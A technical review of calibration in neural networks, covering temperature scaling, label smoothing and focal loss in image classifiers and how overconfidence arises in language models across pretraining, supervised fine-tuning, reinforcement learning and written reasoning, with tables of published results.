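Scaling with a single temperature turned the worst-calibrated network in the comparison into the best-calibrated one. A network's ECE before scaling can therefore be a very poor guide to its ECE afterward.

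### Training through a temperature

Training with a temperature T₀ in the softmax, so that the loss uses z/T₀ instead of the logits z, doesn't reduce overconfidence at the optimum if nothing limits the logits. The network can make every logit T₀ times as large, which cancels the division and gives the same lowest possible loss and the same probabilities as ordinary training.

Only the path of training changes. The gradient on each logit becomes (p − y)/T₀, and a given change in a logit moves z/T₀ by only 1/T₀ as much. In the one-weight model, the margin inside the softmax, v = w/T₀, follows

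$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{e^{-v}}{T_0^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \approx \log\frac{t}{T_0^2}$$

With T₀ = 2, the model takes four times as long to reach the same confidence, but it does reach it.

Weight decay breaks the equivalence, because larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. With the earlier weight decay of 0.0005 and plain gradient descent, the margin inside the softmax settles at 4.7 for T₀ = 2, compared with 5.8 for ordinary training, and the confidence falls from 0.997 to 0.991. Making the weight decay four times as strong would have the same effect, so the temperature adds nothing that an engineer could not get by adjusting weight decay.

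### Powers of the likelihood in Bayesian training

Bayesian training uses a temperature in another place. Instead of choosing one set of weights, it gives every possible set w a probability that depends on a prior belief and on how well w explains the training data D. It then averages the predictions of all the sets. A power λ controls how much the data count:

$$p(w \mid D) \;\propto\; p(w)\; p(D \mid w)^{\lambda}$$

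Bayes' rule has λ = 1. Using any other value is equivalent to counting each training example λ times. Suppose the only unknown is the share of cats among blurry photographs, every share is equally likely beforehand, and the data contain seven cats and three dogs. The predicted probability of a cat is then 0.64 with λ = 0.5, 0.67 (8/12) with λ = 1, and 0.69 with λ = 5.

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues found that their Bayesian image and text classifiers often predicted better when they raised both the prior and the likelihood to a power above 1, which sharpens the distribution over weights. Since neural networks tend to be overconfident, one might have expected a power below 1 to help instead.

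Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- The standard priors may be bad ones, giving too much probability to weights that predict poorly. Sharpening brings the average closer to the prediction of one well-trained network.
- Aitchison pointed out that people who build datasets often discard images whose labels are in dispute. A label that survives may reflect several people who agreed, which would justify counting it more than once.
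- Izmailov and colleagues found in 2021 that most of the benefit disappeared when they trained without data augmentation. Altered copies of an image complicate the question of how many examples the data really contain.

This is consistent with ordinary networks needing temperatures above 1. Averaging over many sets of weights raises the entropy of the predictions, and sharpening removes some of that increase. An ordinary network uses a single set of weights, so no averaging softens its predictions.

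### Which losses still help after scaling

The evidence is fairly consistent that temperature scaling works better on a network trained without label smoothing. Wang, Feng and Zhang compared the two cases directly in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), training a ResNet-32 on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 News, five times each. They tested label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the logits. The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling.

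| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.030 → 0.007 | 0.018 → 0.014 | 0.019 → 0.012 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 → 0.010 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.029 → 0.027 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.014 | 0.081 → 0.039 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| 20 News | 0.208 → 0.031 | 0.059 → 0.052 | 0.133 → 0.027 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

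Before scaling, cross-entropy was the worst of the four losses on every dataset. After scaling, it was the best or tied for best on all three image datasets, and only the logit penalty beat it on 20 News. Some differences were small, and on CIFAR-100 cross-entropy and label smoothing were practically equal.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to a loss of information. They measured how hard each training image was by the epoch from which the network classified it correctly until the end of training. After ordinary training, the largest logits covered a wide range, and easy images could be told apart from hard ones. With label smoothing or the logit penalty, the largest logits fell in a narrow range where easy and hard images overlapped. Temperature scaling cannot restore this distinction because the logits no longer contain it. This loss of information would also explain why smoothing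 harms selective classification.

Their design has two weaknesses. They chose each method's strength by its ECE on the test data before scaling, but a weaker setting might have done better after scaling. They also judged the results by ECE, which does not show whether the probabilities became less informative.

Minderer and colleagues reached the same conclusion about smoothing on a larger scale. They trained EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing and tested it on images with five levels of corruption. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing always improved calibration, and the best amount depended on the level of corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level. They recommend training without smoothing and correcting the temperature afterwards.

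### The contrary results for focal loss

Wang and colleagues found that focal loss gave no benefit after temperature scaling, while Mukhoti and colleagues usually found one. Komisarenko and Kull's experiments help explain the difference because they also report log loss. They trained ResNet-50s five times per setting, and all the figures here were measured after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Training loss | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
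|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 0.16 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal, γ = 3 | 94.3% | 0.19 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.6% | 0.88 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal, γ = 3 | 77.3% | 0.81 | 0.013 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 49.9% | 2.21 | 0.056 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Focal, γ = 3 | 51.6% | 2.04 | 0.022 |

Focal loss improved both measures on the two harder datasets but worsened both on CIFAR-10, where the network makes few errors. Log loss after scaling mostly reflects refinement error, so the gains on the harder datasets go beyond what temperature scaling can provide. Focal loss almost stops training on an example once the network is confident about it. This may limit memorisation, which would matter most where the gap between training and test accuracy is large.

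Komisarenko and Kull also tested whether a more flexible correction could close the gap. On Tiny-ImageNet, applying φ, with its own fitted γ, as well as a temperature to the cross-entropy network lowered its ECE from 0.056 to 0.037, over half of the way to the focal network's ECE. Log loss fell only from 2.21 to 2.19, so most of the focal network's advantage in log loss comes from training.

The strength of the loss, set by γ, may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used γ = 5 on CIFAR-100, and accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.4%. Komisarenko and Kull used γ = 3, and accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The positive results are also not fully independent, because Komisarenko and Kull largely copied Mukhoti and colleagues' training settings.

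Wang and colleagues even tried the opposite of focal loss, which gives extra weight to examples the network is already confident about:

$$L = -(1+p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

This made the networks more overconfident in most cases, but after temperature scaling they had lower ECE than networks trained with cross-entropy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Plain cross-entropy did well on SVHN, and focal loss with γ = 1 was best on 20 News, which had the fewest training examples.

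Some losses also help with inputs unlike the training data, where temperature scaling helps little. Wei and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network also accepted 50% of photographs of house numbers, which belong to no CIFAR-10 class. Logit normalisation cut this to 8%. Mukhoti and colleagues measured how often a house-number photograph received a higher-entropy prediction than a CIFAR-10 image. Focal loss raised this figure from 62% to 97% for a ResNet-110, but only from 97% to 98% for a WideResNet.

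### Comparisons since 2025

Recent work further supports temperature scaling, though few of the comparisons are complete. *OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (2025) compares ordinary gradient descent with an optimiser that removes the part of each gradient parallel to the weights. In its ResNet-18 experiment, the two optimisers differed slightly in ECE before temperature scaling, but both had an ECE of 0.015 afterwards, with temperatures of 2.80 for ordinary gradient descent and 2.66 for the new optimiser.

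*Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) found that temperature scaling calibrated its networks about as well as a loss that penalises calibration error during training. Unlike temperature scaling, the loss needs no calibration set, so all labelled scans can go into training, which is useful when they are scarce.

*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* compared its method, which sets a temperature for each input, with three recent training losses. Its method had the lowest ECE in all four settings. One of the losses, MDCA, which adds a calibration penalty to the training objective, raised a Vision Transformer's ECE on ImageNet from 0.056 to 0.108. But the networks trained with these losses were not temperature-scaled, so the comparison cannot show whether the losses would improve calibration further after scaling.

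A fair test applies the same correction to every network. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* does this in its benchmark, testing each training method with the same five corrections, three of which use the network's internal features. The strength of each loss, like α in label smoothing, should be chosen to minimize validation log loss after correction.

Wang and colleagues suggested treating training and correction as a single problem. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) does this with nested optimisation, fitting the correction as part of training. The method works with ordinary cross-entropy and with losses designed for calibration.

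## At which stage of training language models become overconfident

Developers train language models in stages, and calibration can change at each stage. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise cross-entropy, while reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, maximises a reward. Calibration has two meanings for language models, and a model can be calibrated in one sense but overconfident in the other.

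### Tokens and answers

A language model has next-token calibration if, for example, 80% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 80% come next in the text. It has what Mattei and Loureiro call semantic calibration if 80% of the answers to questions to which it gives a probability of 80% are right.

The probability of a wording is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the probability of an answer is the sum over all its wordings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.2, "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.1, and some sentence naming Lyon with 0.2. The answer Paris then has probability 0.8, although no single wording has a probability above 0.5.

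To measure this, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. The answer to a multiple-choice question with lettered options is a single token, so the two notions are nearly the same there. Much of the early evidence comes from such questions.

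Next-token probabilities reflect what people write, which can differ from what is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A model that is well calibrated on text is therefore well calibrated on facts only where the text represents the facts fairly.

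### Pretraining

In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a huge corpus from the tokens before it. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives the prediction that would minimise the loss on the corpus itself:

$$p(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k}) = \frac{\text{count}(x_{1:k+1})}{\text{count}(x_{1:k})}$$

If a phrase occurs 1,000 times in the training corpus and "cat" follows it 700 times, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. The conflicting continuations keep the logits finite, as the conflicting labels did for identical photographs. But most long passages occur only once, and for those the loss is lowest when the model gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed. A model that reached this minimum would have memorised the corpus.

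A language model has little opportunity to become overconfident by memorising its training data during a single pass. It predicts each passage before any update based on it, so the loss on a new batch is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. On average, a gradient step on that batch therefore moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on unseen text too. This is no longer true on a second pass, because the model can lower the training loss partly by memorising. Carrell and colleagues' image networks became overconfident on repeated images but not on new ones. Repeating text may do little harm while the loss on held-out text is still falling, although calibration error can start to rise before that loss does.

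Nakkiran and colleagues think language models are better calibrated than image classifiers because their developers usually stop training before the held-out loss rises. Developers of image classifiers, who care about the error rate, often train past that point.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for why a model near the minimum should be calibrated. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Multiply the probabilities of all texts in A by a factor s, then rescale everything to sum to 1. If p is the true distribution and p̂ the model's, the expected loss changes by

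$$\log\big(1 + (s-1)\,\hat{p}(A)\big) - p(A)\log s$$

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), so s = 1 minimizes the loss only if the model assigns A its true probability. If the model assigns A a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8, setting s to 0.44 lowers the loss by 0.04 nats. Training should find such a simple rescaling, as with Błasiok and colleagues' smooth corrections. The slope condition applies to only one threshold at a time, so it is a weaker test of calibration than ECE.

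A calibrated model can still write falsehoods. If the corpus never mentions someone's birthday, a calibrated model that names a date should spread its probability over the whole year, and whichever date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. The model's confidence in that date is correctly low, but a reader who sees only the date cannot tell. Kalai and colleagues proved that for arbitrary facts like birthdays, the error rate of a calibrated base model (one with pretraining only) should be at least about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the corpus.

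### Evidence that base models are calibrated

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early evidence. On part of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the probabilities that the pretrained model gave to the answers A to D closely matched how often those answers were right. Calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and calibration improved with model size and with example questions in the prompt. Good calibration required the prompt to list the lettered options, and replacing one of them with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

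Nakkiran and colleagues extended the evidence to open-ended answers in over 650 experiments. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, on two sets each of maths problems and factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, unlike in the multiple-choice tests. Accuracy also made little difference, since a weak model can be calibrated if its sampled answers differ often enough.

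Their explanation extends Błasiok and colleagues' theorem from single predictions to whole answers. The condition is now that the loss can't be lowered by adjustments such as "whenever confidence in the top answer is 70%, make every wording of that answer less likely". To learn such an adjustment during pretraining, the network has to compute how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first token. It can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when a problem takes ten steps to solve.

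The paper tested this by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's own distribution of final answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where the add-on succeeded. The theorem is proved, but the claim that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn remains a conjecture.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss on far less data, typically with one reference response per prompt, and often repeats the data for several epochs. Suppose a dataset contains 100 requests for a poem about the sea, and half of the reference poems rhyme. On the first pass, the model can learn only that about half of such poems rhyme. On later passes, it can learn which requests came with rhyming poems, just as the image network learned the label of each blurry photograph. The loss counts every other acceptable poem as wrong.

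Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, measured the effect on the base version of Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned it on 12,000 competition maths problems to answer without written reasoning, and tested it on 500 others. The table shows the share of test problems the model solved at least once in N attempts.

| Epoch | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
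|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Success on a single attempt rose with every epoch while success over many attempts fell. If p is the probability of a correct answer to a problem, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If the model were equally likely to solve every problem in a single attempt, it would solve 51% of the problems within 16 attempts after the first epoch and 71% after the fourth. The actual figures were 30% and 23%, so its successes became concentrated on fewer problems.

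Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two problems. One model gives probability 1 to the right answer to the first problem and to a wrong answer to the second, so it solves 50% of the problems no matter how many attempts it makes. Another model gives each right answer a probability of 0.1, so its chance of solving each problem is 10% on the first attempt but over 99% within 50 attempts.

They also measured confidence directly, as the probability the model gave to the response it produced by always choosing the most likely token. This confidence rose throughout training, and by the end only a small portion of the highly confident responses were correct. Training on easy problems was the most harmful, and near the end of the first epoch, further training on the easiest ones already made success over many attempts less likely. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

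Fine-tuning also makes responses less varied. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to cross-entropy. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) confirms the loss of variety across several model families, including three models that had only been pretrained before fine-tuning. It concludes that the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning is meant to stop the model from producing unhelpful continuations, so some narrowing is intended, and a loss of variety does not by itself show overconfidence.

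*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) provides clearer evidence by comparing confidence with answer quality over ten epochs of fine-tuning. It reports that the average log-probability of the tokens often rose from one epoch to the next while the quality of the answers fell. Scores based on the consistency of a model's responses tended to err in the other direction.

### The multilingual study

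Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. They fine-tuned three base models on collections of instructions and responses in widely used languages, then tested them on the same multiple-choice questions in many languages. The table gives averages over the 42 languages of GlobalMMLU, which has four options per question. The published entropies are presumably in bits, with a maximum of 2, because they exceed 1.39, the maximum in nats for four options.

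| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 32.6% | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| Gemma2-2B | OpenHermes | 37.2% | 0.95 | 0.317 |
| Gemma2-2B | Tulu3Mixture | 35.9% | 1.25 | 0.185 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 35.4% | 1.86 | 0.041 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 37.2% | 1.56 | 0.053 |
| Mistral-7B | Tulu3Mixture | 39.1% | 1.47 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.1% | 1.59 | 0.023 |
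| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenHermes | 43.9% | 1.35 | 0.071 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu3Mixture | 44.0% | 1.36 | 0.073 |

Entropy fell and ECE rose in all six cases, while accuracy improved by 1 to 5 percentage points. In Yoruba, which the fine-tuning data did not include, confidence rose with no change in accuracy.

Results were less uniform on MMLU-ProX, a harder benchmark with up to ten options in 29 languages. Gemma's ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.171 with OpenHermes, but Mistral's fell from 0.150 to 0.132. Mistral and Llama were poorly calibrated on this benchmark before fine-tuning, possibly because the study scored the full text of each option instead of its letter. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration depends on the format.

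The study shows that supervised fine-tuning can produce overconfidence without reinforcement learning. Memorised labels may not be the only cause, because questions in Yoruba also involve distribution shift. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the network's internal features less varied, which could harm calibration on unfamiliar inputs.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response y to a prompt x, a grader gives it a score R, and training maximises the average score:

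$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

where π_θ is the model's distribution over responses. For maths and code, the grader is often a program that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other.

Suppose a model faces many questions that it cannot tell apart. Answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for 30%. If the model gives A with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p.

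| Probability of A | Expected reward | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.39 |

Cross-entropy is lowest at p = 0.70, but the reward keeps rising until p reaches 1. The reward works like an improper scoring rule that gives a forecaster a score equal to the probability she assigned to the actual outcome. Its slope with respect to the difference between A's and B's logits is 0.4p(1 − p), which is positive for every finite difference. Training therefore keeps increasing the difference, as it does with memorised labels, but more data would not prevent this here because the example already assumes unlimited data.

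The sharper model is also more accurate. Always choosing A gives the right answer to 70% of the questions, while sampling A 70% of the time gives it to 58%. Wagner and Abend similarly note that always naming the likelier side of a biased coin is the best way to predict the next toss, but that knowing the bias requires the probabilities. A model can therefore answer as accurately as possible without preserving the probabilities in its choice of answer.

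A right-or-wrong reward also does not favour answering "I don't know". If that answer scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also points out that a correctness reward does not depend on the model's confidence.

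Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the best p below 1. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best lead of A over B is the starting lead plus the difference in expected reward divided by β. Starting from p = 0.7, the best p is 0.99 for β = 0.1 and 0.78 for β = 1.

### Measurements during reinforcement learning

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. To measure overconfidence separately from gains in accuracy, they computed ECE using only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. This figure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on the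 2024 questions of AIME, a difficult maths competition.

Most of the measured overconfidence was therefore present before this training began. Qwen3-8B had already been through its developer's post-training, so the starting figure is weak evidence of how overconfident the model was after pretraining. The level of confidence is also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues define it as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but a product of 0.88 over 500 tokens would require an average of about 0.9997 per token. The published values may be averages per token, which would not match the share of correct answers even in a perfectly calibrated model. The results are therefore better evidence that training sharpened the model's predictions, since confidence rose, than that the model was overconfident.

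Ma and colleagues also show that, without a term that rewards entropy, at least one optimum puts all the probability on a single response. They state that every optimum does this, but if several responses are correct, any division of the probability among them earns the full reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that, in practice, reward training can still leave much of the probability on single outputs.

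Kadavath and colleagues found that their older models trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated, but that adjusting a single temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several evaluations. Preference training had evidently preserved much of the information about which answers were likely to be right.

### Long written reasoning

The two notions of calibration differ even more when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose a model works through a maths problem 50 times and gets 12 in 35 attempts and 14 in the other 15. Once the reasoning has reached a number, the model gives that number a probability of perhaps 0.99 as the next token, so confidence measured at the final token is nearly total for both answers. Across the attempts, the probability of the answer 12 is 35/50, or 0.70.

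Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence over repeated samples and still found that reasoning disrupted calibration on maths problems, making base models underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right even when it made up only a modest share of the samples. Post-trained models were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder competition-style problems. The base models had been calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so mathematics itself does not explain the miscalibration.

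Other studies find that more reasoning makes models more overconfident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger reasoning budgets could raise small models' confidence without a matching rise in accuracy on problems designed to trap them, though it cautions that the evidence varies with model size. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites Lacombe and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell sharply with longer reasoning while confidence stayed high. When a model states its confidence in words, that statement is generated text, so it may differ from both the next-token probability and the share of sampled answers that agree.

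### How much of this comes from cross-entropy

Testing the same model after each training stage helps to separate the stages' effects. Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral-7B after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and then after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of responses people preferred relative to ones they rejected, so minimising its loss does not require an answer's probability to match how often it is right. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and more so than the two earlier versions.

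How much harm supervised fine-tuning does evidently depends on the model and the data, so this result need not conflict with the multilingual study, where supervised fine-tuning alone caused overconfidence. Mistral-7B, which appears in both comparisons, had the smallest rise in ECE on GlobalMMLU in the multilingual study. Gemma2-2B, which had the largest, was not in the lineage comparison.

Whether cross-entropy causes overconfidence therefore depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, it brings base models close to calibration. In supervised fine-tuning, it can cause overconfidence when the model overfits a small dataset with one reference response per prompt, and more varied data or fewer epochs should reduce this effect. In reinforcement learning, the reward sharpens the model's output distribution, and would do so even if the model entered that stage perfectly calibrated.

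It is unknown how much each training stage contributes to overconfidence in the strongest current models. The newest model in these before-and-after measurements, Qwen3-8B, is small and dates from 2025. Developers of closed models often do not release token probabilities, so outsiders have to estimate them by repeated sampling. Outsiders also rarely have access to the versions from before and after each stage.

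## Raising entropy in language models

Label smoothing and temperature scaling both work on language models, but a language model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens, and an answer usually takes several of them. People also adjust temperature by hand to change what a model writes.

### Label smoothing during fine-tuning

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned base models on collections of instructions and responses, once with hard labels and once with label smoothing at α = 0.1. The table gives their results on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, with five example questions in each prompt.

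| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, hard → smoothed | ECE, hard → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Tulu3Mixture | 60.0% → 60.3% | 0.096 → 0.028 |
| Llama-3-8B | Tulu3Mixture | 65.1% → 64.6% | 0.050 → 0.012 |
| Gemma2-2B | Tulu3Mixture | 53.3% → 53.1% | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 60.2% → 60.2% | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama-3-8B | OpenHermes | 65.4% → 64.6% | 0.038 → 0.016 |
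| Gemma2-2B | OpenHermes | 54.1% → 54.2% | 0.353 → 0.016 |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 57.9% → 59.0% | 0.134 → 0.094 |
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 63.8% → 63.6% | 0.113 → 0.073 |
| Gemma2-2B | Alpaca | 52.8% → 53.2% | 0.343 → 0.125 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in every row and barely changed accuracy. It also lowered ECE in every case on two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. The comparison leaves out temperature scaling, so we can't tell whether smoothing would still help if the hard-label models had a fitted temperature. For image classifiers, smoothing usually did not help when the hard-label models had one.

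With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the target is 0.900001 for the correct token and 0.000001 for each of the others. The correct logit then leads the rest by log 900,001, or 13.7, compared with 4.5 for ten classes. The wrong tokens together get a tenth of the probability, and almost all of them make no sense in context. A model that matched these targets exactly would produce a random token about one time in ten. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 would reduce that to about 0.4% of tokens, because lowering the temperature sharply reduces the probability of very unlikely tokens.

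These targets don't directly explain the better calibration on MMLU. If B is the right answer, the targets for A, C and D are each one in a million, so B's share of the four letters' total probability is 0.999997. If confidence means that share, the improvement must come from how a smoothed network behaves on new questions. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue on theoretical grounds that smoothing leads the network to learn more varied internal features, and that these features help calibration on unfamiliar data.

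Smoothing also increases the memory needed to compute the loss. Efficient implementations of cross-entropy avoid storing every logit, but most of them do not support smoothing, which requires the average of all the logits. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma2-2B's vocabulary of 256,000, a standard implementation used 28 GB of memory to compute the smoothed loss and its gradient. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote an implementation that processes the logits in blocks and uses 1.2 GB.

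### Small models with large vocabularies

In Llama 3 models fine-tuned on the same data, label smoothing helped much less at 3 billion and 1 billion parameters than at 8 billion. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to a limit on how sharp a small model's predictions can be.

The last layer turns a feature vector of D numbers, where D is the hidden size, into K logits. If no feature exceeds σ_h in size and the layer's weights stretch a vector by at most a factor σ_C, the logit vector has a length of at most ρ√D, where ρ = σ_C σ_h. For a given length, the sharpest prediction has one high logit and makes all the others equal. The high logit then leads by

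$$d = \rho\sqrt{\frac{DK}{K-1}}$$

and the entropy H of any prediction satisfies

$$H \;\ge\; \log\big(1+(K-1)e^{-d}\big) + \frac{(K-1)\,d\,e^{-d}}{1+(K-1)e^{-d}}$$

The limit depends strongly on both sizes. The table uses an invented value of ρ = 0.3.

| Hidden size | Vocabulary | Lowest possible entropy | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 128,000 | 0.01 nats | 0.999 |
| 3,072 | 128,000 | 0.13 nats | 0.992 |
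| 2,048 | 128,000 | 2.0 nats | 0.86 |
| 2,048 | 256,000 | 3.6 nats | 0.75 |

If a model's entropy cannot fall below 2 nats, label smoothing has little overconfidence to remove. Smoothing only pulls predictions towards the uniform distribution, so it cannot help an underconfident model.

The inequality is sound, but it may not explain the results. Training can raise ρ by enlarging the weights, so the limit is not fixed. Gemma2-2B also fits the explanation poorly. It has a hidden size of only 2,304 and the largest vocabulary of the three models in the first table, yet it was the most overconfident and gained the most from smoothing. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to soft-capping, which keeps Gemma 2's logits below a fixed ceiling. But soft-capping makes logits smaller, which by their own inequality should raise the lowest possible entropy.

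### Losses that keep fine-tuned models varied

Other fine-tuning losses keep entropy up without giving probability to nonsense. The 2024 work by Li, Chen and colleagues on preserving diversity reverses the direction of the KL divergence and adds a reward for entropy. If q is the true distribution of the next token, the prediction p minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \gamma H(p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_k \propto q_k^{1/(1+\gamma)}$$

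The best prediction is the true distribution at a temperature of 1 + γ. Suppose three tokens can come next, with frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With γ = 0.5, the model learns (0.59, 0.25, 0.16) and gives every other token zero probability. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 gives about (0.63, 0.18, 0.09) and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the whole vocabulary. Li and colleagues found that their method matched cross-entropy on ordinary tests, produced more varied responses and did better with many samples per prompt. Like focal loss, the method has a built-in temperature, so it improves calibration only if that temperature suits the model.

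Chen, Raventós and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on maths problems reduced success over many attempts, proposed training for that success directly. If p is the probability of the reference answer, their loss for N attempts is

$$L_N = -\log\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)$$

With N = 1 it is cross-entropy. For larger N it multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by

$$\frac{N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

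With N = 16, this factor is 0.93 at p = 0.01, 0.40 at p = 0.1 and 0.02 at p = 0.3. Training therefore almost stops on problems where 16 attempts are nearly certain to include a success, and focuses on the problems the model still fails. The loss improved results over many attempts on maths problems and in theorem proving. It can reduce accuracy on a single attempt, because it does little to raise p further once a success in 16 attempts is nearly certain.

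### Fitting a temperature to answers

For multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling works as it does for an image classifier. The prompt ends where the answer letter should come, and we keep only the logits for A, B, C and D. Suppose these are 21, 18, 17 and 17. A softmax over the four gives A a probability of 0.92, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.67. We need only a set of labelled questions to fit the temperature.

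The difficulty is that people use one language model for many tasks, often without labels for the one at hand. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network to predict a temperature for each task. The network reads the language model's internal features for a question and outputs a positive number. The average over all the questions in a task is the task's temperature:

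$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(\phi(x_i))$$

where φ(x_i) stands for the features of question i and ψ for the small network. Training minimises log loss on tasks that do have labels, with a mild preference for temperatures near 1. A new task needs only unlabelled questions.

They tested this on Llama-2-Chat 7B by leaving out each of MMLU's 57 subjects in turn. The table gives averages over the subjects.

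| Temperature | Uses the subject's own labels | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.260 | 1.760 |
| One T fitted on the other subjects | No | 0.119 | 1.253 |
| Predicted for the subject | No | 0.078 | 1.220 |
| Fitted on the subject | Yes | 0.062 | 1.205 |

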